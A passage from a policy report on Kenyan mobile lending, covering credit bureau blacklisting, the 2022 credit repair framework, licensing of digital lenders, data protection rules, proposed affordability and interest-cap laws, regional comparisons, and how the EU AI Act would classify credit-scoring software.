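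In April 2020, the Central Bank of Kenya withdrew the approvals that had let unregulated app lenders and other credit-only companies send data to the credit bureaus. Its statement, quoted in The Standard's *List of mobile loan apps barred from accessing CRB services*, cited "numerous public complaints" about misuse of the system and lenders' poor response to customers. A footnote in the bank's 2022 release confirms that the bureaus deleted these lenders' borrowers that month.

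The deletion probably helped only a small share of the people with listings. Applying MicroSave's rates to its borrower numbers gives about 67,000 people with a bad loan from the three app lenders in its data, against about 1.9 million with one from a bank-telecom lender. More app lenders may have been reporting by 2020, but banks were clearly the main source of listings. Tala and Branch had been reporting voluntarily so that customers could build a credit history, and those who had repaid on time presumably lost that history too.

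New regulations that took effect the same month bar lenders from reporting a debt of KSh 1,000 or less and make a person's first clearance certificate free. If the bureaus also applied this threshold to old entries, it would have removed about 13 million of the 42 million negative records.

The floor appears to apply to the amount owed rather than the amount borrowed, so it excludes fewer loans than it seems to. Someone who borrows KSh 1,000 from M-Shwari and misses the due date owes about KSh 1,150 after the second fee, so the bank can still report the default. Only a loan of up to about KSh 870 would stay under the floor.

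The government also suspended new listings twice because of the pandemic. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Expiry of the Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information* describes a six-month pause that ended on 30 September 2020. The bank's *Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information for Borrowers* announced a twelve-month pause for loans under KSh 5 million that went bad from October 2021. Neither pause helped people whose loans were already in default, and the bank still counted 4.2 million listed borrowers just after the second ended.

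### The credit repair framework of 2022

On 14 November 2022, the Central Bank announced a scheme for those 4.2 million people. It covered phone loans of 30 days or less from banks and microfinance banks. The lender took at least 50% off the debt, changed the borrower's status from non-performing to performing, and agreed a plan to repay the rest by 31 May 2023. A borrower with the average debt still owed about KSh 3,600, or KSh 600 a month for six months.

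The offer was less generous than it looks. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Circular No. 4 of 2022* (2022) told banks that most of the eligible loans were already written off, so banks were mostly discounting money they no longer expected to collect. Borrowers who did not keep to the plan were also classed as non-performing again when the scheme ended.

The number of people who benefited is unclear. Kamau (2026), in *Ruto*, reports President William Ruto's claim that the government's Hustler Fund has helped about 2 million people get off the blacklist. This is a politician's account of his own programme, and it is not obvious how a new loan from the Fund would clear an old debt to a bank. The repair framework, which started in the same month as the Fund, may have changed the status of some of the 2 million.

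### From yes or no to a score

When Kenya's credit reporting system began in 2010, banks shared only information about bad loans. From 2013 they could also share good records, but many lenders still checked only for bad ones. The 2020 regulations tried to change this by requiring bureaus to calculate a credit score for everyone on file. Lenders must consider the score when they decide on a loan and set its price, and they face a KSh 2 million penalty for refusing someone on the score alone.

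Lenders seem to have been slow to comply. In November 2022, the Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Circular No. 2 of 2022* (2022) reminded banks of these duties. The next day, the Central Bank of Kenya's *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework* (2022) said that every credit report must now open with a warning against refusing credit because of the score alone. It also explained that scores reflect payment behaviour, the type and length of the loan, and total debt, so a late phone loan should count for less than an unpaid mortgage. The release does not include the bureaus' actual weights.

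Lenders can easily comply with the ban on refusing people "solely" because of a score. One large Kenyan bank, described earlier, gives the bureau's score 85% of the weight in its final score. Suppose both parts run from 0 to 100 and the bank lends to anyone above 60. An applicant with a bureau score of 50 gets 42.5 points from it and at most 15 from the bank's own data, for a maximum of 57.5. The bank has used two factors, but the applicant's bureau score was low enough to rule them out whatever the bank's own data showed.

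The change from listings to scores also affects whether AI law applies. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers systems that infer their outputs from data, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The table applies this distinction to each step.

| Step | What the software does | Does it predict anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a late loan | Compares the due date with today's date | No |
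| Reporting to the bureau | Sends a file of flagged loans | No |
| Yes-or-no check | Looks up the applicant's ID number | No |
| Bureau score | Combines payment record, loan type, length and total debt | Yes |
| Lender's own score | Combines the bureau score with other data | Yes |

Most of the early exclusion came from the top three rows of the table, so millions of people lost access to credit through steps that needed no AI. A bureau score is more likely to fall under AI regulation, though one from an expert scorecard might not. (In Europe, a court has also ruled on when a bureau's score counts as the decision itself.) So Kenya's reforms probably made the process fairer and more likely to count as AI.

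### The exclusion loop

Critics of blacklisting worry that defaulting on one small loan makes a person more likely to default again. Banks refuse borrowers who are listed, who then turn to lenders that don't check the credit bureaus and charge more. These more expensive loans are harder to repay.

Evidence supports parts of this. Many app lenders told MicroSave that they did not use credit bureau data, and a bureau listing did not automatically stop anyone from borrowing by phone. Prices rose steeply from one kind of lender to the next. In 2019, banks could charge no more than 13% a year on ordinary loans, while M-Shwari charged 90%, Tala 180% and an app called Kopa Chapaa 621%. At those rates, borrowing KSh 1,000 for 30 days costs about KSh 11, 74, 148 and 510 respectively.

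The jump from 13% to 180% probably overstates what a listing cost most people. In MicroSave's data, 77% of borrowers had taken only digital loans, and many of them could not have got an ordinary bank loan anyway. In Johnen and colleagues' survey, people with conventional bank loans earned nearly twice as much as digital borrowers. A typical borrower realistically lost access to bank-telecom loans, and borrowing from an app lender instead cost roughly twice as much.

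Neither study measured the loop itself. Johnen and colleagues found that the share of adults with conventional bank credit stayed about the same from 2012 to 2018, while the share who had borrowed digitally rose from zero to 21%. This counts against the early hope that phone loans would give people a credit history and lead them to cheaper bank loans, but it doesn't show that listings held them back.

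The KSh 1,000 floor would offer a good test of whether being listed leads people to borrow from expensive lenders. A lender can report someone who owes KSh 1,050 but not someone who owes KSh 950, and the two are otherwise much alike. If those just above the floor later borrowed more from expensive lenders than those just below it, the listing would be the likely cause. But researchers would also need loan records from the app lenders, whose data left the bureaus in 2020.

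### The case for credit reporting

Credit bureaus let lenders see what an applicant already owes elsewhere. In 2018, 29% of app loans in MicroSave's data were non-performing, compared with 6% of bank-telecom loans. MicroSave suggests that one reason may be that app lenders ignore bureau data, but there are probably others, since bank-telecom lenders also have better data and can seize savings. Bureau data also has gaps because reporting is monthly, so a borrower can take out and default on a 14-day loan before it shows up.

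Reporting also gives borrowers a reason to repay loans that have no collateral. Gubbins and Totolo think this helped make digital credit possible in Kenya, though they call the size of the effect an open question. Without the threat of being reported, lenders might charge everyone more, refuse more people or rely more on calls to relatives. The Central Bank argues that a good record should earn a borrower a cheaper loan.

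That last benefit depends on lenders reporting the customers who repay, but a digital lender that reveals its reliable borrowers can lose them to competitors. It loses little by reporting defaulters. Johnen and colleagues recommend that regulators enforce full reporting and have lenders text borrowers about every report, good or bad. They also warn that if lenders keep treating any default as a reason to refuse credit, reporting every default would put more people on the blacklist.

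## How long did regulation take, and what did each step change?

Kenya passed a law on app lenders in December 2021, nine years after M-Shwari opened. By then the country had a data protection law, and the Central Bank had stopped app lenders from reporting to the credit bureaus. The table lists the main steps on lending and personal data.

| Date | Step in Kenya | Years since M-Shwari |
|---|---|---|
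| November 2012 | M-Shwari opens | 0 |
| 2018 | CGAP publishes data on defaults and calls for slower growth | about 6 |
| November 2019 | Data Protection Act | 7.0 |
| December 2021 | Central Bank of Kenya (Amendment) Act, the first licensing law for digital lenders | 9.0 |
| March 2022 | Digital Credit Providers Regulations | 9.3 |
| September 2022 | First ten licences | 9.8 |
| December 2024 | Business Laws (Amendment) Act, which extends licensing to all lenders that take no deposits | 12.1 |
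| August 2025 | Draft of new regulations | 12.7 |
| About the start of October 2026 | Final regulations published | 13.8 |

The nine-year figure overstates the delay, because M-Shwari is a bank product and the Central Bank has supervised the bank behind it from the start. The 2021 law covered lenders without a banking licence. Tala, one of the first such lenders, opened in March 2014, so the gap for app lenders is closer to seven years and nine months. The law came only about three years after the 2018 warnings.

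Critics had attacked M-Shwari's price as early as 2014, but CGAP was the first to publish data on millions of loans. It also found that 19% of digital borrowers in Kenya and 27% in Tanzania had not fully understood the costs, had faced unexpected fees or had a lender unexpectedly take money from their accounts. CGAP suggested that donors stop subsidising these loans and instead pay for regulators to collect data. It also raised the idea of rules on reckless lending, which did not appear in a Kenyan draft until 2026.

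### Why it took so long

Kenya's banking rules exist largely to protect depositors and the stability of the financial system, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Legislation and Guidelines*. App lenders lend their investors' money and have no depositors, so no financial regulator had clear power over them. When the Central Bank got that power, it called them "previously unregulated", in a statement quoted in ITWeb Africa's *Central Bank of Kenya reins in digital lenders*. The bank had urged lawmakers to speed up the legislation, according to Informer East Africa.

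Earlier, in 2018, the Treasury published a draft Financial Markets Conduct Bill that would have put all retail lenders under a new authority, but the bill never became law.

Starting an app lender was cheap because it took only a registered company, an app and some money to lend. One company could also run several apps, as Whitepath and Ceres Tech did. Regulators therefore faced hundreds of small firms instead of a few large ones. Development organisations had also spent years promoting digital credit as a way to reach people without bank accounts, and there was little data to contradict them.

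The lack of legal power explains only part of the delay. The Central Bank could have acted at any time on bank-telecom loans, which produced most of the negative listings. Kenya capped banks' interest rates between 2016 and 2019, but M-Shwari kept its 7.5% charge because the bank treated it as a fee, not interest. A law against contact scraping was already in force two years before the licensing law.

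### What the Data Protection Act added

The Data Protection Act requires companies to tell people how they will use personal data and bars them from sharing it with third parties without consent (Okenye 2021, *Investigations Begin on Debt-Shaming Digital Lenders on Personal Data Abuse*). From November 2019, a lender that copied a borrower's address book for "credit scoring" and then called the people in it was very probably breaking this law.

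Enforcement came much later. Kenya had no Data Commissioner until November 2020. A year after that, the Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, was investigating 67 complaints about lending apps. The Whitepath fine came in April 2023, three years and five months after the Act. Okenye also cites a 2021 Ernst & Young report in which 41% of firms had passed clients' data to outside companies, and 53% of those had done so without approval. This amounts to about 22% of all the firms, so the problem went well beyond a few rogue lenders.

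Section 35 of the Act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has legal effects or affects them significantly. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, allowed by another law, or made with the person's consent. It must then notify the person in writing that software alone made the decision, and the person can ask the company to reconsider it or make a new decision with a human involved.

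If an app refuses a trader a KSh 5,000 loan within seconds, the lender can probably rely on one of the exceptions in section 35, since she applied for a contract and accepted the app's terms. She should still get the notice, and she can ask for a person to review her application. But the reviewer will probably have little to go on except the same score, and section 35 does not require a different result.

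Section 35 covers any automated decision, which makes it usefully broader than a law on AI. It applies to simple software that refuses everyone with a negative listing as well as to a trained model. The section is less useful to people who get a loan they can't afford, since few borrowers would contest an approval. It also doesn't apply to collectors' phone calls, because people decide to make them. None of the Data Commissioner's rulings described earlier was about a refused loan, which suggests that few applicants know of this right or find it worth using.

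### What the 2022 rules forbade

The 2022 regulations required digital lenders to get a licence and gave those already operating six months to apply. They also banned several of the practices that had caused the most complaints:

- Lenders may not use a customer's contact list to collect a debt.
- They and their agents may not use obscene or profane language to shame customers or their contacts, according to Informer East Africa.
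- They may not use threatening, defamatory or humiliating methods to recover loans, as The Star's *Digital lenders tighten verification as CBK rules bite* (2026) summarises the rules.
- They may not report defaults of KSh 1,000 or less to a credit bureau. Lenders that do so face fines and closure, according to The Standard's *Central Bank rescues borrowers from fangs of digital loan sharks*.

These bans closely match two of the three harms in this report. They do much less about the third, over-indebtedness, because none of them concerns whether a borrower can afford the loan. The rules mainly required transparency on price, although the Central Bank listed high cost first among its reasons for making them.

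The contact ban doesn't stop a lender from collecting contacts for scoring. The Data Protection Act partly fills this gap, since it covers both the collection and later use of the data.

### From digital lenders to all lenders

In December 2024, Parliament replaced "digital credit business" in the Central Bank of Kenya Act with "non-deposit taking credit providers" (Kombo, 2025, *Kenya Tightens Grip on Digital Lenders With New CBK Regulations*). According to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), the bank had meant the 2021 law to cover every lender that no other law regulated, but the word "digital" had confused the industry and the public. The new wording brings in buy-now-pay-later firms, asset finance companies and anyone else who lends to the public, according to the lawyers Indokhomi, Amutete and Nduta.

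The 2024 Act also gave the Central Bank clearer grounds for punishing lenders. The bank can suspend or revoke the licence of a lender that fails to resolve a customer's complaint in the required time or imposes unjustifiable charges, according to Spencer West's *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*.

The Central Bank of Kenya published draft regulations on 7 August 2025 (Afriwise, *The Draft Central Bank of Kenya (Non-Deposit Taking Credit Providers) Regulations, 2025*) and took comments until 5 September (CIO Africa, *Kenya’s Credit Sector Faces Fresh Oversight Under CBK Draft Rule*). Under the draft (Central Bank of Kenya, 2025), a lender with more than KSh 20 million of initial capital needs a licence. A smaller lender can register instead, which takes less paperwork and usually avoids the bank's check on whether its managers are fit to run a lender. It must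 apply for a licence once its capital, borrowings or loan book passes KSh 20 million. At KSh 1,000 a loan, it could have 20,000 loans outstanding before needing a licence.

Under the draft, a lender applying for a licence must describe its computer system, credit policy and pricing. It doesn't have to provide evidence of how accurate its scoring model is or whether the model treats groups of loan applicants differently, though the bank can ask for any other information it wants.

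Banks, microfinance banks and savings cooperatives are exempt from these rules because other laws regulate them. The rules therefore don't cover M-Shwari, Fuliza and KCB's phone loans, which are by far the larger part of the market. They also don't cover Branch, once a typical app lender, which now operates as a microfinance bank. A Kenyan with loans from Tala and M-Shwari has different protections on each.

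### Are the 2026 regulations in force?

Kenya's replacement for its 2022 mobile lending regulations is probably in force. In July 2026, the Central Bank still listed the 2022 regulations as current and the replacement as a draft. On 3 October, Business Daily described the new regulations as just published by the bank's governor, Kamau Thugge. According to the impact statement from May, the 2022 regulations lapse once the new ones are published. Kenyan regulations normally take effect on publication unless they set another date, although Parliament can still annul them.

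The impact statement outlines the debt collection rules but doesn't give their wording. One part of the regulations covers how lenders assess, pay out and collect loans, and another covers consumer protection, including non-performing loans and complaints. The main announced change is an enforceable code of conduct, with penalties for lenders that break it. The 2022 bans on shaming borrowers and using their contacts probably remain, since the bank says the new text strengthens consumer protection.

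One new rule applies repayments first to the principal, then to fees and charges, and last to interest, according to Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans*. This can save borrowers money on loans with daily interest. For example, a borrower with a KSh 1,000 loan at 0.5% a day pays KSh 600 after 30 days, when KSh 150 of interest is due. If the payment goes to the principal first, KSh 400 of principal remains, and after another 30 days the borrower owes KSh 610 in all. If it goes to interest first, KSh 550 of principal remains and the borrower owes KSh 632.50. The order makes no difference to a flat fee like M-Shwari's.

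### Licences and complaints

Licensing started slowly and then sped up. The table starts from the total of 126 in July 2025 and adds each later batch. The September total is the July total plus the 27 new licences that Dekow (2025) reported in *CBK licenses 27 digital credit providers amid consumer protection debate*. The next two rows come from TechTrendsKE's *CBK Adds 32 Digital Lenders* (2026) and the last two from Capital FM.

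| Date | New licences | Total |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | | 126 |
| September 2025 | 27 | 153 |
| December 2025 | 42 | 195 |
| April 2026 | 32 | 227 |
| July 2026 | 25 | 252 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 281 |

The Central Bank took about 40 months to license the first 126 lenders, or roughly three a month, and has since licensed about ten a month. Fewer than a third of the more than 900 applications it has received since March 2022 have succeeded. At the current pace, licensing the rest would take another five years. Applicants account for part of the delay, since the bank says it is waiting for many of them to send documents. The 2025 draft would let the bank drop an application if the applicant doesn't respond for three months.

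Anyone can look up a lender in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026), which gives each company's contact details and licence date. But it lists lenders by company name, and borrowers often know only the name of the app.

Licensing doesn't seem to have reduced lending. Licensed lenders' outstanding loans rose 24%, from KSh 133.5 billion in February 2026 to KSh 165.1 billion in August. The number of licensed lenders grew 29% over the same period, so the average loan book fell slightly, from about KSh 685 million to KSh 655 million. This supports the earlier suspicion that much of the growth comes from newly licensed lenders being added to the official figures.

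It is harder to tell whether harassment has fallen, since there seems to be no published yearly count of complaints about lenders. The 67 complaints under investigation in November 2021 covered the whole industry, while Whitepath alone had drawn close to 150 by the time it was fined in 2023. That could mean more harassment or just more people who knew where to complain. In TechTrendsKE's *Kenya’s Rogue Digital Lenders Under Fire for Debt Shaming and Privacy Breaches*, Kassait has since said that complaints are falling, but the article gives no numbers.

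In the same article, probably from about September 2025, Kassait said her office had asked the Central Bank to revoke the licences of two repeat offenders. It is unclear whether the bank did so. Reporters had also found that some lenders had gone back to texting borrowers' contacts. One text asked the recipient to "urge them to pay NOW" over a KSh 1,720 loan from Chapeo Capital that was a week overdue.

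In Kenya, the Data Commissioner handles the complaints, but only the Central Bank can close a lender down. Their decisions don't always seem to align. The Central Bank licensed Platinum Credit in September 2025, and TechTrendsKE lists the company among the lenders named in complaints about harassment and debt-shaming. Those complaints are not findings of guilt, but the licence doesn't prove that the company has a clean record.

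### What lenders object to

The lenders' association wants tougher enforcement. Its chair, Kevin Mutiso, told TechTrendsKE that there was "a perception that regulation can be managed" and urged the Central Bank to act fast. Tougher enforcement makes commercial sense for lenders that follow the rules, because competitors that shame borrowers can collect more and lend to riskier people.

The objections to the 2026 regulations are mostly about money and clarity. Business Daily reported steep fee increases and a new fine of KSh 1 million for paying the annual fee late. If the fine also applies to small registered lenders, which start with less than KSh 20 million in capital, it would cost them more than 5% of that capital. The impact statement had said there would be no additional regulatory cost. Its section on costs and benefits discusses banks that break the Banking Act, which suggests it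 was copied from a statement about other regulations. Lenders can fairly complain that nobody seems to have worked out what the rules would cost them.

Analysts also told Business Daily that the new order of repayment was unclear. In the 2025 draft, "charges" includes interest, so if the final text kept that definition, a rule that puts charges ahead of interest contradicts itself.

Spencer West was concerned that the draft's scope was "very broad". Widening the scope in 2024 closed a loophole, but it also means the staff who supervise loan apps must now deal with asset financiers and shops' credit partners.

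### Rules that are still proposals

A draft Financial Consumer Protection Framework from March 2026, backed by the Central Bank and the regulators of capital markets and communications, is the proposal most relevant to over-indebtedness. It would require lenders to assess affordability by checking whether a borrower's income, expenses and existing debts allow repayment without hardship. Lenders would have to use "appropriately reliable information" and document the result, according to TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans*. They would also have to consider rescheduling a struggling borrower's debt before enforcing it. Unlike the licensing rules, the framework would also cover banks and mobile money providers.

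TechCabal's article opens by presenting the duty as settled, but the Central Bank still listed the framework as a draft in July. The article also cites "default rates" of more than 80% on loans below KSh 1,000 and about 69% on loans between KSh 1,000 and KSh 5,000, which probably have the same flaw as the 83.1% figure discussed earlier. Borrowers who cut back on food to repay their loans are better evidence for affordability checks.

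The cost of affordability checks matters a lot for small loans. In the earlier example of a KSh 1,000 loan with a KSh 150 fee, the lender breaks even when about 11.3% of borrowers default. If a check adds KSh 30 per loan, the break-even default rate falls to about 8.7%, so the lender would have to turn away riskier applicants or charge more. Software that reads M-Pesa messages could do the check for much less. Fuliza earns about KSh 2 on an average overdraft repaid within three days, which is too little to pay for a separate check on each overdraft, so Safaricom's partner banks would have to check customers when they set the limit.

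The effect depends largely on what regulators count as reliable information. If they require payslips, lenders will have to refuse many traders and casual workers, the people digital credit was supposed to serve. If they accept any estimate of income from phone data, lenders could relabel their existing scores as income estimates. A sensible compromise would be to accept M-Pesa records as evidence of income but require lenders to count borrowers' debts to other lenders, which most default-risk scores don't do properly.

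A second proposal, the Consumer Protection (Amendment) Bill, 2026, reached Parliament around the start of December. It would apply the *in duplum* rule to all credit providers, capping the interest a lender can recover on a defaulted loan at the principal outstanding at the time of default. Banks in Kenya have had to follow a similar rule since 2007. The bill follows a 2025 public petition, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

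This cap would mainly constrain the most expensive apps and have little effect on the better-known lenders. Even if the borrower never repays, a KSh 1,000 loan costs at most KSh 180 in fees and duty from M-Shwari, and less than KSh 300 from Tala at its lowest rate. At the 621% a year that Kopa Chapaa charged in 2019, interest on the same loan would reach the KSh 1,000 limit after about 59 days.

Accounts of the bill differ on what the cap covers. In one, lenders could recover collection costs on top of the capped interest. But George Murugara, who chairs the committee behind the bill, said the cap covers interest, fees and penalties together. If collection costs fall outside the cap, lenders could reclassify some of their other charges as collection costs. The Central Bank would also decide when a loan becomes non-performing, and that date fixes the cap.

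Neither proposal deals with the scoring model itself. The closest step so far is the Central Bank's warning in September 2026 that banks need its approval before they let AI approve or reject loans (Ngugi, *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*). The warning is separate from Kenya's AI bill, and because it is addressed to banks, it covers the lenders that the 2022 and 2026 regulations leave out.

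### Tanzania and Uganda

Tanzania and Uganda both had a licensing law for lenders that take no deposits before Kenya did.

| | Kenya | Tanzania | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| First major bank-telecom loan | M-Shwari, 2012 | M-Pawa, 2014 | MoKash, 2016 |
| Licensing law that covers non-deposit-taking lenders | 2021 | 2018 | 2016 |
| Data protection law | 2019 | 2022 | 2019 |

Tanzania's Microfinance Act of 2018 sorts small lenders into tiers. Companies that lend without taking deposits are in the second tier, and the Bank of Tanzania licenses them. The bank issued guidance specific to digital lenders in August 2024, covering areas such as pricing, privacy and debt collection. That November it named 69 unlicensed lending apps and platforms and warned the public against them. The country's data protection law took effect in May 2023, so for most of the app lenders' early years Tanzanians had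 no general privacy law to rely on when a lender called their relatives.

Uganda regulates app lenders as money lenders under its Tier 4 Microfinance Institutions and Money Lenders Act of 2016. The Uganda Microfinance Regulatory Authority licenses them and has since added guidelines for digital lending. In August 2024 the government capped money lenders' interest at 2.8% a month, far below the 15% in the earlier examples. On a KSh 1,000 loan, a lender could charge KSh 28 a month. If handling the loan cost KSh 20, the lender would break even only if fewer than 1% of borrowers defaulted, so lenders that obey the cap can hardly make small loans to strangers. The cap doesn't apply to banks, so MoKash can charge more. Uganda doesn't seem to have acted against unlicensed apps on the same scale as Tanzania.

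These dates weaken the argument that Kenya's delay was mainly due to a lack of legal power. Tanzania had required licences for years before its central bank listed 69 unlicensed apps. An app lender can reach customers without an office in the country, so a regulator that waits for applications will see only the lenders that choose to apply. Kenya's later law has probably brought more lenders under supervision, because the Central Bank publishes its list, Google asks Kenyan loan apps for proof of a licence, and the Data Commissioner takes complaints about any lender, licensed or not.

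## How do use-based risk tiers classify a mobile loan?

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that decides whether someone gets a phone loan is a high-risk AI system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness. Much of the other software behind the same loan falls outside that tier, and a simple scorecard doing the same job as the model may too. The tier's duties do not apply until 2 December 2027.

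The EU AI Act covers AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output people use there, so it doesn't bind a Kenyan company that lends only to Kenyans. But it is the best-known law that regulates AI systems according to their use, and applying it to M-Shwari or Tala shows how such a law separates high-risk uses from others.

### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page divides AI systems into four levels of risk and lists nine banned practices at the top level. Two of these are relevant to lending. The first is AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including their economic situation, to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The second is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did.

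Ordinary credit scoring is not social scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a lender may score people on relevant financial data as long as it doesn't treat them unjustifiably or disproportionately, or rely on unrelated social data. M-Pesa records are clearly financial, but a lender would find it harder to defend counting the selfies on an applicant's phone, which one of Smith's interviewees linked to poor repayment. A European lender that refused people for taking selfies might be using a banned social scoring system, not just a high-risk one.

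A system is high-risk only if it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including policing, employment and essential services. The Commission can change the listed uses only by a formal procedure.

The tier below that imposes transparency duties. For example, a lender that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions must tell them they are talking to a machine. All other AI systems carry almost no duties, though companies must support their staff's understanding of AI whichever tier their systems are in.

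### What the credit entry covers

Point 5(b) of Annex III, the entry for credit, covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, but not those used to detect financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The European Commission explains how it interprets those words in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The table applies that interpretation to the software a phone lender might use.

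| Software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores loan applicants | Yes | It evaluates creditworthiness |
| Credit bureau's score, sold to lenders | Yes | The company that sets the score need not be the one that uses it |
| Model that raises or lowers loan limits | Very probably | It decides how much credit a person can get |
| Separate model that only sets the price | No | Pricing alone is not on the list |
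| Fraud check | No | The exception covers it |
| Model that chooses whom to send adverts | No | It does not assess creditworthiness |
| Model that watches existing loans for signs of default | No | It works after the lender has granted the loan |

The entry applies only to credit that counts as an essential service. The Commission includes ordinary loans and overdrafts that support a payment, and the latter describes Fuliza almost exactly. It also includes public microcredit schemes, so a European version of the Hustler Fund would be covered. It excludes premium credit cards, borrowing to trade shares, and special loans such as those for holidays. An app lender could hardly use that last exclusion, because it rarely controls what borrowers do with the money. A system intended for both essential and other credit is high-risk. To avoid that classification, the provider has to show that its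 system is only for non-essential credit.

The entry also covers only natural persons, meaning people and not companies. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, but one of its examples excludes a system that scores an unincorporated business owner using only business data. This distinction fits phone lending poorly. A kiosk owner who takes payments and buys her own groceries through one M-Pesa account has no separate business data, so a model that used the account's records would be high-risk, while one that used only the records of a merchant till might not be.

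The fraud exception is probably the widest gap in the entry. A system whose main purpose is detecting fraud stays outside the high-risk tier even if the lender uses its output to judge creditworthiness. The start-up Moonshot, for example, checks whether other people have used an applicant's handset to borrow. Such a check could lead a lender to refuse someone who shares a phone with relatives, but it would count as fraud detection, so the high-risk duties would not apply.

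The distinction between scoring and pricing is also hard to apply to small loans. The entry excludes a pricing model, even one that uses a credit score, but covers a single system that both scores and prices. The Commission also treats separate parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. When a lender charges riskier customers more, the price helps determine whom it can approve, as the earlier break-even calculations showed. Its pricing model should therefore usually count as part of the high-risk system, but the lender would have good reason to argue otherwise.

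### Intended purpose and the way out of the tier

A system's tier depends on its intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the company that uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market or into use, so the tier does not depend on what later happens to borrowers.

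A lender can become a provider by changing the purpose of someone else's software. Suppose a data company markets a household budgeting tool that reads a customer's text messages and summarises income and spending. The tool is not high-risk as sold, but a lender that uses it to decide who gets loans takes on the provider's duties.

In the EU, a credit-scoring model remains high-risk even if a human reviews its scores. Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act covers only decisions made by software alone, so a bank there could avoid that section by having an officer genuinely consider each score.

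The Act does have an exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems that are on the list but have little influence on decisions. A provider can use it if the system is intended only to do one of the following:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- find patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the case;
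- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies. Meeting one condition is enough, so the provider does not have to show separately that the system is harmless.

Software that sorts a customer's M-Pesa messages into wages, rent and betting is part of the credit scoring system when its results go into the score. The Commission would then classify the sorting and scoring together, even though the sorting might look like a procedural task.

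The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, and a credit-scoring model does this to predict whether a borrower will repay. A system that scores individual borrowers therefore has practically no way to use the exemption, even if the lender calls its score "preparatory" because an officer signs off each loan.

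### Is a scorecard AI?

These duties apply only if the software is an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

Under this definition, the kind of expert scorecard new lenders start with is probably not AI, because the software only adds up points that credit officers set and infers nothing from data. A model that finds complex patterns in thousands of past loans is clearly AI.

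Logistic regression, which one large Kenyan bank uses, is a borderline case under the European Commission's definition of an AI system. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that definition list it among established methods that can fall outside because they do little more than basic data processing. But that passage is about speeding up or improving mathematical optimisation, and it is unclear whether the Commission meant it to cover credit scoring. A lender could argue that it does. The opposing argument seems stronger, because the weights come from past loans and the output is a prediction about a person, so the system infers in the way the definition describes. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems count a score based on payment behaviour and income as high-risk, whatever method produced it.

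A loan officer might decide to take one point off an applicant's score for regular betting, while a regression on old loans might put the deduction at 0.9 points. The lender runs almost identical software in both cases, multiplying each trait by its weight and adding up the results. An applicant can't tell the difference, yet the first version is probably outside the Act and the second may be inside it. A lender could also move into the tier without changing its product, by replacing its officers' guesses with weights trained on its first loans.

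The Commission's guidelines won't settle the question. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes in its discussion of the draft on high-risk systems that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### What the high-risk tier requires

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have more to do. The table gives the main duties in plain words.

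| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for a phone lender |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them, and keep doing so while the model is in use |
| Data quality | Provider | Train and test on data that represent the people being scored, and check for bias |
| Records | Both | Document how the model works and log its operation; the lender keeps the logs for at least six months |
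| Instructions | Provider | Explain the model's purpose, accuracy and known limits to the lender using it |
| Human oversight | Both | Let trained staff understand, override and stop the model |
| Accuracy and security | Provider | Reach a suitable level of accuracy, state it, and protect the model against errors and attacks |
| Notice | Deployer | Tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them |

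The data duty depends on where the provider intends the model to be used. A company that trained its model on borrowers in Nairobi would have to consider whether the data also represent people in remote counties, where fewer people have smartphones. A lender making thousands of loans an hour could meet the human oversight duty by having staff monitor the results, investigate odd ones and switch the model off if necessary. A person wouldn't have to approve every loan.

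For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside auditor, before putting the model on the market. National financial supervisors then enforce the duties on the financial institutions they already regulate.

Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which most private deployers don't have to do. The lender must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what specific harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the regulator. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission announced a draft standard questionnaire for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), and it is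 taking comments until 15 January 2027.

Borrowers also gain a right to an explanation. If a lender bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision significantly affects a borrower in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A trader refused a KSh 5,000 loan could learn, for example, that an old default counted heavily against her. Unlike Kenya's section 35, this right also covers decisions with a human involved, but it doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider.

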